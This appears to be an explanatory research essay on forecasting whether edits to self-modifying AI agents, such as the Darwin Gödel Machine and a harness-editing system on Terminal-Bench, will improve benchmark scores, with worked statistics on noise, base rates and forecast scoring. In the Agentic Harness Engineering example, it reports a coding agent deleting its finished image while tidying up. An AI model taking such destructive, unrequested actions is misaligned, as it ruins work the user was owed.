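# Predicting the effect of a change to an AI system before adopting it

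## What a change forecast is and how to score one

An AI agent consists of a language model, with weights fixed during training, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness consists of the model's prompts, the tools it can call, its memory, and the code that controls what happens after each step. Developers mostly tune the harness by hand, but researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own. The same idea extends to systems that alter their own training.

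Each such edit can be kept or rejected. The version in use is the incumbent, and the version the edit would produce is the candidate. The edit's net gain is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same tasks. A change forecast is a prediction about that gain, or about something close to it, that a person, formula or model makes before anyone has tested the candidate. Forecasts are of interest because tests cost money and are noisier than they look.

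### The loop of proposing, testing and keeping

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that improves its own code. It starts out simple: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running shell commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Its main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects on GitHub, where hidden tests decide whether the agent's patch resolves the issue. The system keeps an archive of working agents, and one iteration goes like this:

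1. The program draws a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c), where s is its score and c the number of its working children. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% a weight of about 0.05. Good agents get most of the attempts and poor ones still get a few.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log on a task it failed, hidden-test results included, and proposes one general improvement. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, explains that the program often draws this task at random from the parent's failures and at other times substitutes a standing goal, such as dealing with empty patches.
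3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy is the candidate, and the parent is the incumbent for purposes of comparison.
4. The candidate attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The archive takes in every candidate that compiles and can still edit a codebase. The program discards the rest.

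Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. One edit let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and another made it retry when its patch was empty or changed only test files.

Under the rule in step 5, a candidate that scores below its parent still goes into the archive, and selection happens later, when the program draws the next parent. Zhang and colleagues also ran two other versions. One always builds on the latest working agent and reached 23.0%, and the other always builds on the best scorer and reached 39.7%. These figures appear to come from one run each, so the gap between 39.7% and 50.0% could be partly luck. Many other systems use a stricter rule and replace the current version only when the candidate scores higher. A mistaken adoption does more harm under that rule because every later change builds on it.

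### Proof as the original standard

The name of the system refers to an older proposal with a much higher bar. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The initial code contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code itself, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a rewriting program and a proof, until one of the proofs ends in a statement of this form:

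utility(switch now) > utility(do not switch now)

Then, and only then, the machine runs the rewriting program.

The right-hand side includes the possibility that the machine, if it does not switch now, will keep searching and find a better rewrite later. The theorem therefore compares this rewrite with everything the unmodified machine might still discover, which is why Schmidhuber can show that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The proof does not need exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than installing it takes, without knowing the utility of either choice.

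Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must skip good rewrites whose value it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other proofs exist but are too long for a real machine's time and memory.

For learned systems, the difficulty starts earlier than that. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seemingly helpful change, adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Its effect depends on how the model was trained and on the setting, so a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that imply how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new tool description, on bug reports nobody has written yet, and no one has such axioms. The obstacle is getting a model of the system and then the proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical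 Gödel Machines* that randomness is not the obstacle, because Schmidhuber's utilities are already expectations.

So people turned to observation instead. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that the Gödel machine had not yet been implemented, and proposed judging an improvement by its observed effect on performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine measures that effect with benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The drawback is that a score on 60 tasks is evidence about tasks like those 60, whereas the theorem covered the machine's whole future.

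### Forecasts, partial runs and full tests

Short of proof, there are three ways to learn something about an edit before adopting it.

The forecasts that take the least compute never run the candidate. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) give a language model the current agent, its results on each task, the proposed code change and the archive of earlier changes. The model returns probabilities for the outcome of each task, and the average of the expected task scores is the candidate's predicted score. This takes a few model calls, with prompts that get longer as the archive grows.

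The next step is a partial run, such as the ten-task stage above. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at about 350 dollars, so ten tasks cost roughly 58. Ten tasks are enough to catch a broken agent, and only 51.3% of the generated agents kept basic code-editing ability. Stopping the other 39 or so after ten tasks saves about 290 dollars each, or over 11,000 dollars in the whole run, if a broken agent costs as much per task as a working one. Ten tasks are too few for much else, such as distinguishing a gain of 4 points from a loss of 4.

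A full test runs the candidate copy on all or a large part of the benchmark. At the same rate, 200 tasks cost nearly $1,200. The complete run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, and the measurements still had wide error bars.

Whether a forecast is worth making depends on these prices. Suppose its only use is to drop unpromising changes untested. Let C be the cost of a test, c the cost of a forecast, s the share of changes that the forecast would drop, m the share of all changes that are good and get dropped by mistake, and V the value of a good change. The forecast pays for itself when

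s × C > c + m × V

Suppose a test costs 350 dollars, a forecast costs 2 dollars (an invented figure), half of all changes are dropped, and one change in twenty is both good and dropped. The forecast then pays as long as a good change is worth less than about 3,460 dollars. On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises in several languages that Zhang and colleagues ran with a cheaper model, 60 tasks cost about 5 dollars. With the other numbers unchanged, the forecast pays only if a good change is worth less than 10 dollars, so nobody would bother to make one. Dropping half the changes by coin toss would save the same amount of testing, so a forecast also has to lose fewer good changes than a coin toss would.

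Besides saving tests, a forecast is useful because the proposer can act on it while the edit is still a draft. When the edit is a training run, the candidate does not exist until the training is done, so a forecast is the only evidence available beforehand.

### What there is to forecast

The simplest thing to forecast is direction, meaning whether the net gain will be positive. That is enough to decide whether to keep or drop a change if it has no other downsides, but it usually does. Zhang and colleagues found that their higher-scoring agents also cost more to run, and when an edit makes every future task more expensive, the size of the gain matters too.

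Ranking the changes correctly matters when there are several candidates and only enough money to test one or two. A forecaster can get every effect size wrong, for instance by predicting double the true effect each time, and still rank the candidates well enough to identify the right one to test.

The most detailed target is the outcome on each task. A fix is a task that goes from fail to pass, a break is one that goes from pass to fail, and the net gain is fixes minus breaks. Per-task outcomes are useful because very different edits can have the same net gain. An edit that fixes 4 tasks and breaks none gains as much as one that fixes 11 and breaks 7, but the second causes seven specific failures that somement might repair. A forecaster can also predict the net gain correctly while being wrong about which tasks change. Xie and colleagues also separate wrong answers from missing ones, because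 both score zero but need different repairs.

A forecast can also target an edit's usefulness as a starting point for further edits, which can differ from its immediate gain. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that kept only edits that improved the score would have ended that lineage at iteration 4. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by what its designers call clade-level metaproductivity, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Schmidhuber's theorem also addressed this target, because it compared whole futures. This target is the hardest to score because the outcome arrives many edits later and depends on everything that happened in between.

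### A worked example: 11 fixes and 7 breaks

Suppose the current system passes 60 of 100 tasks. On the same tasks, the changed system fixes 11 of the 40 failures and breaks 7 of the 60 successes, so it passes 64, a net gain of 4 points. This mix of fixes and breakages is realistic. According to He's count from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

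How far should anyone trust the 4 points? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks, and asks how much the result would vary from draw to draw. Give each task a difference d: +1 for a fix, −1 for a break, 0 if nothing changed. The mean of d is 0.04, which is the net gain. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that mean, is

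standard error = √(variance of d / n)

The variance here is (18 − 100 × 0.04²)/99, or about 0.18, so the standard error is √(0.18/100) = 0.042, or 4.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −4.3 to +12.3 points, so the edit may well have made the agent worse.

This is a paired comparison because it compares the two versions on each task. With only the two totals, 60 and 64, we would have to combine their standard errors (4.9 and 4.8 points), which gives 6.9 points. Pairing reduces this to 4.2 points because the versions mostly pass and fail the same tasks, with 53 passed by both and 29 failed by both. In Miller's terms, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores. Getting down to 4.2 points without pairing would take about 2.6 times as many tasks. Pairing requires no extra runs, provided somebody has saved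 the results for each task.

The 82 tasks whose results did not change add almost nothing to the noise, so one can look only at the 18 that did and ask how likely 11 or more fixes would be if fixes and breaks were equally likely. Wu and colleagues use this exact binomial test, which gives a probability of 24% for the example. If the same rates of fixing and breaking held on a larger benchmark, it would take around 430 tasks to barely distinguish a measured gain of 4 points from zero. Running the candidate alone on that many tasks would cost about 2,500 dollars at SWE-bench prices.

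Some of the 18 may have nothing to do with the edit. Language models' answers vary between runs, so a task that an agent solves half the time will change its result between two runs half the time. If 36 of the 100 tasks were like that, rerunning the unedited incumbent would produce, on average, 9 "fixes" and 9 "breaks". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from sampling these particular tasks. The total variance is the sum of the two. Averaging each version's results over several attempts per task reduces only prediction noise, so reducing data noise requires more tasks.

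Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach conventional statistical significance without pairing or averaging over repeated runs, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. Repeated runs should help at least as much when comparing an agent with its lightly edited copy, because the two resemble each other more than most pairs of models do. This is an inference from Wang's results on similar models, as Wang did not measure self-edited agents.

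The 4.2-point figure is also a rough lower bound, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be more than three times the naive one. This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for an error of that size would raise 4.2 points to between 7 and 10.5. The correction may be smaller here, because some of the variation Messing studied comes from prompts and AI judges, and a benchmark with fixed tests has no judge.

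### Scoring a forecast

The test results determine the forecast's score, which means little without a naive baseline for comparison. The most useful baseline is "no change", which predicts that every task keeps its present result and every net gain is zero. In the worked example, "no change" is right on 82 of the 100 tasks, so a forecaster with 80% accuracy per task does worse than the baseline.

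For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which is too easy to beat. If 30% of past changes helped, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21, so a score of 0.20 on direction shows almost no insight into particular changes. For task outcomes in the worked example, forecasting "no change" for every task scores 0.18. A forecaster who knew only the overall rates (7 of 60 passes break, 11 of 40 failures get fixed) and applied the first to every passing task and the second to every failing task would score 0.14.

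Precision and recall suit forecasts that name the tasks expected to change. Precision is the share of named tasks that changed as forecast. Recall is the share of all changed tasks that the forecaster had named.

precision = correctly named / all named

recall = correctly named / all that changed

If a forecaster names 10 tasks as fixes and 4 of them are among the 11 real ones, precision is 40% and recall is 36%. Picking at random from the 40 failed tasks would give 27.5% precision on average, so 40% is only a modest improvement. For breaks, random precision is 12%, so 40% would be impressive. Neither precision nor recall means much without the other. A forecast of "no change" has zero recall because it names no tasks, while naming all 40 failed tasks gives perfect recall but only the random level of precision.

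The remaining measures apply to forecasts of size, made for several changes. Four invented ones are enough to show how they differ:

| Change | Forecast gain (points) | Measured gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +8 | +3 |
| B | +4 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | −4 | −3 |

The mean signed error is the average of forecast minus measured gain. Here it is +2, so the forecaster is too optimistic by 2 points on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so the mean squared error is needed too. The mean squared error is 9 for this forecaster and 5 for "no change". Xie and colleagues also use a centred version, which removes the mean bias before squaring. Here that gives 9 − 2² = 5, so even without its optimism the forecaster only matches "no change".

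Rank correlation ignores sizes and compares orderings. Spearman's version, for n changes without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones. The forecaster above scores 1. A forecast of "no change" ties all the candidates, so its rank correlation is undefined. The natural baseline is therefore a random order, which can score well by chance when there are few candidates. With four candidates, a random order scores 0.8 or more one time in six.

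R² compares the forecaster's squared errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average measured gain every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of measured gains from their average)

A perfect forecast gets 1, the baseline gets 0, and a forecast worse than the baseline goes below zero. The forecaster above, whose ranking was perfect, gets 1 − 36/20 = −0.8. Some papers report the squared correlation under the same name, and that would be 1 here, because correlation disregards both bias and scale. The slope explains the discrepancy. Fit the line

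measured gain = a + b × forecast gain

and b comes out at 0.5, with a at −1. A slope of 1 means that forecasts have the right size, and a slope of 0.5 means that the differences between them are twice too large. This forecaster knows a good deal and exaggerates it, which is a much better position than knowing nothing, because exaggeration is correctable. "No change" never varies its forecast, so it has no slope; a forecaster whose numbers had no relation to the results would have a slope near zero.

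R² can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed on gains or on final scores. Suppose the parent systems in an archive have scores with a standard deviation of 12 points, and each edit raises or lowers the score by 3 points, with an average change of zero. A forecast of "no change", which predicts that each candidate will match its parent's score, gets an R² of about 0.94 on final scores and zero on gains.

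Noise in the tests also limits how well any forecaster can score. If true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and each measurement on a 100-task test has a standard error of 4.2 points, even someone who knew every true gain would get an expected R² of only about 0.34, because true gains account for only 9 of the nearly 27 units of variance in the measured gains. An R² of 0.3 would be close to the best possible on these tests. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the highest expected R² rises to about 0.83, so an R² of 0.3 would be mediocre.

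## How often proposed changes help

The base rate is how often, and by how much, comparable past changes helped. A forecast should start there because nearly every proposed edit comes with a good argument. A person or model has read a failure log, found a plausible cause and written a remedy, but that was also true of the past edits that did nothing or made things worse. Psychologists call an estimate from comparable past cases the outside view. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a paper about failed building projects, concludes that the outside view forecasts most projects more accurately than case-by-case reasoning, though it can miss unprecedented outcomes. The instructions for language-model forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also advise setting the base rate first and then weighing the specifics.

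### Building a base rate from a log

For each past change, the log should record the parent version, whether the candidate ran, and the results on every task that both versions attempted. Any estimate of how often changes help should count every attempt, not only the edits the system kept. In *Self-WSP* (2026), where a language model edits its own weights, the selection rule kept 12% of the valid edits, but the kept edits often hurt. The 12% is therefore not the share of edits that helped, and the scores of the kept edits would overstate how well the rest did.

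The rate at which candidates fail to run should be estimated separately, because the chance that an attempt helps is the chance that it yields a working candidate times the chance that a working candidate is better. Leaving out the failures can change the conclusion. For example, one standing goal of the Darwin Gödel Machine is to keep the agent within its context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. In He's analysis of the system, among candidates that worked and attempted at least 50 tasks, every one with this goal hit the limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of attempts with the goal produced a candidate that worked and attempted that many tasks, against 40% of other attempts. Over all attempts, those with the goal were 3 percentage points more likely to produce a working candidate that hit the limit less often than its parent, a difference that could easily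 be luck.

Some logs omit failed attempts. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) describes a system that discards any edit that does not apply cleanly to the code and draws another, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often an attempt fails. Other logs contain the same failure many times. In one search in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), 72 of 74 attempts failed because the agent kept repeating one outdated function call. When the agent was given a record of that error, 31 of its 39 attempts were valid. That one bug had reduced the success rate to 3%, so it's better to count such failures by cause.

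Finally, part of the spread in measured gains is re-test noise. Variances add, so

real spread = √(measured spread² − noise²)

where the noise is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same version. The direct way to get it is to rerun the unedited incumbent a few times. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gives a small example: a second evaluation of an unchanged prompt altered 1 of 42 outcomes, while an edited prompt altered ten.

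### The Darwin Gödel Machine's record

He analysed the public logs of six runs, covering three versions of the system on SWE-bench and Polyglot. In the full system's SWE-bench run, 49% of attempts produced a working agent. The table gives the net gains of the working edits in points and the results of a simulation discussed below.

| SWE-bench run | Edits scored | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Best score | Simulated best score: median (5–95% range) |
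| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 39 | +1.1 | 7.2 | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Initial agent writes every edit | 24 | −0.7 | 6.9 | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 25 | +0.1 | 3.3 | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The average change of +1.1 points has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true average could be zero or as high as 3. The run that always built on the latest working agent suggests that it is towards the low end of that range. That run adopted every working edit, however the edit scored, so its score should have drifted upwards if edits helped on average. It started at 20% and never passed 23.3%. In He's simulations of that run, an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would probably have taken the score above 23.3%.

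Darzi and colleagues report similar results. One of their comparison methods begins by taking the first edit to the starting agent that can be applied, with no selection. Over twelve runs for each of two models on two benchmarks, these edited agents' average held-out scores differed from the starting agent's by −0.6, 0.0, −0.6 and +0.2 points.

The spread is harder to estimate, because nobody reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. If the edits in the latest-agent run had no effect, their 3.3-point spread is all noise. If the full system's run was about as noisy, the real spread of its edits is √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points.

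That noise figure may be too low. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 58 tasks, the median would mean about 6.2 points of noise in the difference between two runs, leaving a real spread of only 3.6 points. The highest standard deviation would give 7.5 points of noise, more than the whole measured spread. These agents used other models, so the figures may not transfer. But the latest-agent run stayed near 20%, where an agent probably fails most tasks every time, and that alone would make it less noisy than a run that climbs to 50%.

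### Whether edits fix the failures that prompted them

An edit's target is the failed task it starts from. If reading about the failure helps, the edit should fix the target more often than the parent's other failures. The comparison is fair because the system draws the target at random. Suppose a parent has 40 failures and the candidate fixes 5 of them. If the choice of target made no difference, the target would have a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of being one of those five. Adding up these probabilities over all edits gives the number of fixed targets expected by chance.

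Of the 145 edits with a working candidate that had attempted its target, 12 fixed the target, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The fix rate was 8.3% for targets and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0).

An ordinary significance test could mislead here because each edit affects which parents are available later. He therefore uses a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each edit, at fair odds, that the target will be among the fixes. If targets have no advantage, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however the edits depend on one another. This gambler would have finished with 15 cents. A rougher calculation gives an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points with this data and a 72% chance for 6 points, so a small advantage could have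 gone unnoticed.

The result makes sense because the proposals are general by design, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures in two projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. If such an edit fixed all failures equally often, it would raise the score without helping the target task more than the other failed tasks. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits based on a failed task gained 0.33 points on average, and edits with a standing goal from the designers gained 0.34. So for this system, knowing which failure prompted an edit is no reason to raise the forecast, even for that task.

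### How scores rise when the average edit does nothing

The full system's score still rose from 20% to 50%, and selection may be enough to explain the gain. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 6 points. If the search tries several edits and builds mostly on the ones that helped, the score rises, and the bad edits only use up computing time.

He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times under this assumption. He drew each edit's true effect from a distribution with mean zero and the estimated real spread, and scaled the effect down as the agent approached a perfect score. The simulation used each run's measured rate of working candidates, added 2.3 points of noise to every evaluation, and followed the original rules for choosing parents and filling the archive. The median best score for the full system was 51%, almost exactly the real run's score.

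The simulation does not establish that selection produced the rise, only that it could have. Its inputs came from the same runs it reproduces, and a range of 37% to 65% would have fit many other results. The latest-agent run was almost certain to match, because the simulation assumes that edits in that run have no real effect. If the real spread in the full system is closer to 3.6 points than 6.4, there is less variation to select from, so the simulated rise should be smaller. A small positive average effect also remains possible.

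Self-editing may also have helped by producing more working candidates. When the initial agent wrote every edit, the share of working candidates fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. When agents edited themselves, the share rose from 43% to 55%.

A steeply rising score is weak evidence that the next edit will help. A gain of 30 points over 80 attempts averages less than 0.4 points per attempt, and most of the gain came from choosing well among the results.

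### When fixing the target raises the score

He also ran controlled experiments in which the editor is given the failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. In one of them, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using three lines of instructions, then revised those instructions after it was shown one of its failures. This time 14 of the 27 revisions fixed the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of the revisions scored higher than the original.

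The revisions broke far more cases than they fixed. The original instructions gave 37 failures and 143 successes. The revisions fixed 28% of the failures and broke 31% of the successes, or about 10 fixes and 44 breaks. Because successes outnumbered failures nearly four to one, a revision had to fix failures at nearly four times the rate at which it broke successes to keep the total number of successes the same. In more than half of the breaks, the answer exceeded the length limit or came in a format the scorer did not accept, often because the model had rewritten the line that controls length and format.

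Revisions helped more when He first deliberately added bad rules to the instructions, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Many failures then had a single cause that an edit could remove. The average revision fixed about 21 questions, broke about 11 and raised the score by 5.4 points.

A second study did not allow edits to the format line and scored the results on held-out questions. It kept the target failure the same and varied which failure it showed the model. Qwen3-4B fixed the target about 64% of the time when shown that failure and 44% when shown another from the same category, a difference of 20 points (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and could be chance. When the instructions contained a planted rule, Qwen3-4B's held-out scores rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the feedback and on how much the model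 could edit. Without a planted rule, they fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points. After eight rounds of revision, the gains were 13 to 15 points with a planted rule and roughly zero without one.

The shared cause doesn't have to be artificial. In the same study, an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs made systematic mistakes of its own, such as comparing dollars with cents. Edits to the right part of its instructions or helper code raised its held-out score by 9.8 points. This figure is optimistic because the experimenter chose that part using knowledge an editor would normally lack.

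So fixes carried over to other tasks mainly when those tasks failed for the same reason and the edit could address it. He does not call this established, since systems with planted errors also start from lower scores and have more room to improve. Still, a forecaster may find it useful to ask how many of the other failures have the same cause as the target failure.

### A starting forecast for a new edit

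Suppose someone proposes an edit to a coding agent much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Based on the log, the edit has a 49% chance of producing a working candidate. The mean gain of +1.1 points is uncertain and the other evidence suggests a smaller one, so this estimate assumes that the true gains of working candidates are normally distributed with a mean of +0.5 points and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A working candidate then has a 53% chance of being truly better than its parent. Overall, the edit has a 26% chance of producing an improvement and about a 12% chance of producing a gain of 5 points or more. With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, those overall chances would be 27% and 5%.

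Suppose the forecaster reads the edit and sees that it rewrites the instructions on answer format. In the Qwen3-4B experiment without planted rules, 1 of the 4 revisions that beat the original rewrote those instructions (25%), compared with 17 of the 23 that didn't beat it (74%). Seeing such a rewrite should therefore multiply the odds of improvement by 25/74, or about a third. That ratio depends on four successes by one small model, so a cautious forecaster might only halve the odds. A working candidate's 53% chance of improvement is odds of 1.13 to 1. Halving those odds gives 0.56 to 1, or 36%, and lowers the chance for the whole attempt from 26% to 18%. If the candidate later turns out to run properly, the forecast rises to 36%, because the 49% chance of its running properly no longer applies.

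### Signs of a badly chosen comparison class

Forecasts based on past edits assume that those edits resemble the new one. When they don't, the forecasts tend to err repeatedly in the same direction. A common cause is that a system runs out of easy improvements. Ji and Ding (2026) report in *Rehearse* that, in the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that improves the code behind published machine-learning papers, the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards. The mean gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A single rate pooled across all iterations would be too low early on and too high later. Even the 43% may be too high, because any measured improvement counts as helpful, and with a noisy metric a change that does nothing would appear to help about half the time.

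Another sign is that the rate changes a lot when one splits the log by something known in advance, such as the method or the type of task. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one automatic prompt optimizer rarely left a model below its baseline on chess puzzles, while two others did so more than half the time. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) reports that 17 of 54 optimization runs failed to raise the test score. Thirteen of those were on a single benchmark, where the initial prompt already scored 91%. These rates are for whole runs, each of which can try many prompts, so they would be the wrong class for a single edit.

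Splitting changes into too many classes makes the estimates for each class less reliable. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts across 60 combinations of edit feature and task type. Edits that added redundant material were associated with gains 6 points lower on sequential reasoning and 3 points higher on commonsense questions. But of the 11 combinations that appeared significant when tested individually, only 2 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the commonsense result was not one of them. Small classes also give noisy estimates. A 50% success rate has a standard error of about 6 points with 80 attempts and 16 points with 10.

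People who pick comparable cases from memory tend to pick the ones that come to mind most easily. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) finds this bias in earlier forecasting methods. It is safer to write down the rule for including past edits before looking at how they turned out.

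## Naming the tasks a change will fix and break

A forecast about one edit is much easier to check if it names the tasks the edit will fix or break. One test can check the forecast "this will fix tasks 12 and 31 and may break task 5", whereas almost any result is consistent with "this should make the agent more reliable". A single result can't refute a base rate either, because a base rate describes a whole class of edits.

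*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent edits a coding agent's harness. Before each test, the editing agent must write down which tasks it expects each edit to fix and which tasks the edit might break.

### The change manifest

The system works on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a web server. The coding agent starts with a single tool for running shell commands. Its harness is split into files by type, including the system prompt, tool code, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps). The editing agent can change these files but not the tests or the model's settings. One round goes like this:

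1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The program compares the results with the previous round's and checks them against the forecasts for the latest edits.
3. It restores the old files for any edit it rejects. Each edit is a separate commit in Git, a version-control system, so the program can undo one without touching the others.
4. A debugging agent reads the logs and reports why each task failed or succeeded.
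5. The editing agent reads the reports and the verdicts, makes new edits, and writes a change manifest with one entry per edit.

Each entry records the evidence of failure, the inferred cause, the edit and the files it changes, the tasks the edit is expected to fix, and the tasks it might break. It also includes the editing agent's reason for choosing that part of the harness.

For example, one task asks for a program that renders an image. In both attempts, the coding agent produced a correct image and checked it, but failed the task because it then deleted the image while tidying up. The editing agent added a prompt rule against destroying finished work and a guard in the shell tool that blocks such deletions. It predicted that these edits would fix this task and three others. In the next test, the coding agent passed the image task in both attempts. Two of the other tasks also recovered,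 and the third, setting up a Git web server, partly recovered.

This was a good forecast, but both entries listed the same four tasks and the program tested both edits together, so the result can't show whether the prompt rule contributed anything. Rollback has a similar problem, because removing an edit leaves a combination that the program has not tested, and the program adds new edits before the next test.

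The lists can also leave out an edit's real benefit. An early set of prompt rules helped the agent pass the database-recovery task, which was not among the expected fixes. Judging the edit only by the listed tasks would not count that improvement.

### Accuracy over nine rounds

Lin and colleagues ran the system once, for ten rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in all three roles. The best score was 77.0%, up from 69.7%. They compared nine rounds of forecasts with the results and calculated precision and recall.

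| Forecast | Precision | Precision of random picks | Recall | Recall of random picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Breaks | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

A third of the fixes the editing agent predicted happened, and it had predicted about half of all the fixes that happened. It was much worse at predicting breaks. Of the 43 breaks it predicted, 5 happened, and so did another 40 that it had not predicted.

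The fivefold advantage on fixes is partly due to a weak baseline, which appears to pick at random from all 89 tasks. (There were 45 breaks in 9 × 89 task results, or 5.6%, which is exactly the random precision for breaks.) Only a failing task can be fixed, and the editing agent knows which tasks failed. The baselines imply about 5.8 fixes and 9.4 forecasts of fixes per round. At a typical score of 73%, about 24 tasks fail, and picking at random from those would give a precision of about 24% and a recall of about 39%. If tasks that pass one attempt in two also count as fixable, the pool might be 35 tasks, and the figures would be about 17% and 27%. By this rough estimate, the editing agent did between 1.3 and 2 times as well as someone who knew only which tasks were failing.

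A fair baseline for the predicted breaks is random picks from the 65 or so passing tasks. Forty-three random picks would include 3.3 real breaks on average, and five or more about 23% of the time. There is little evidence here of skill at predicting breaks.

Some of the breaks were probably noise that no forecast could have predicted. This is an inference, since nobody reran the unedited harness to measure the noise. If the agent solves a task half the time and attempts it twice per round, its number of passes will fall from one round to the next 31% of the time even if nothing changes. If any such fall counts as a break, sixteen tasks like this would produce five breaks per round on average, which is the number observed. The same noise makes the forecasts of fixes look more accurate than they are. After the agent fails both attempts at a task like this, it will do better in the next round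 75% of the time, even if the edit has no effect.

### Why breaks are harder to foresee

Part of the difference comes from base rates. In a typical round, about 8% of passing tasks broke, while roughly a fifth of failing tasks got fixed, so the same predictive skill yields lower precision on breaks.

The editing agent also studies failures more closely than successes. Its instructions require evidence of failure for every edit, but for tasks at risk it only has to consider what might go wrong. Failure logs usually contain the mistake to be repaired. The debugging agent also reports on successful tasks, but those reports are less useful for predicting what an edit will break, because success logs don't mark which steps depend on the behaviour being changed. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

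Some breaks follow a recognisable pattern, in which editing for a new type of task can undo gains on an earlier one. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, adapted two self-editing systems, including the one by Lin and colleagues, to a simple coding agent. They let each system edit the harness for one type of task and then for another, and retested the agent on the original tasks. In one sequence, the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 82% to 96%. After five more rounds of editing for SWT-Bench, where the agent must write tests that expose a bug, the SWE-bench score fell to zero.

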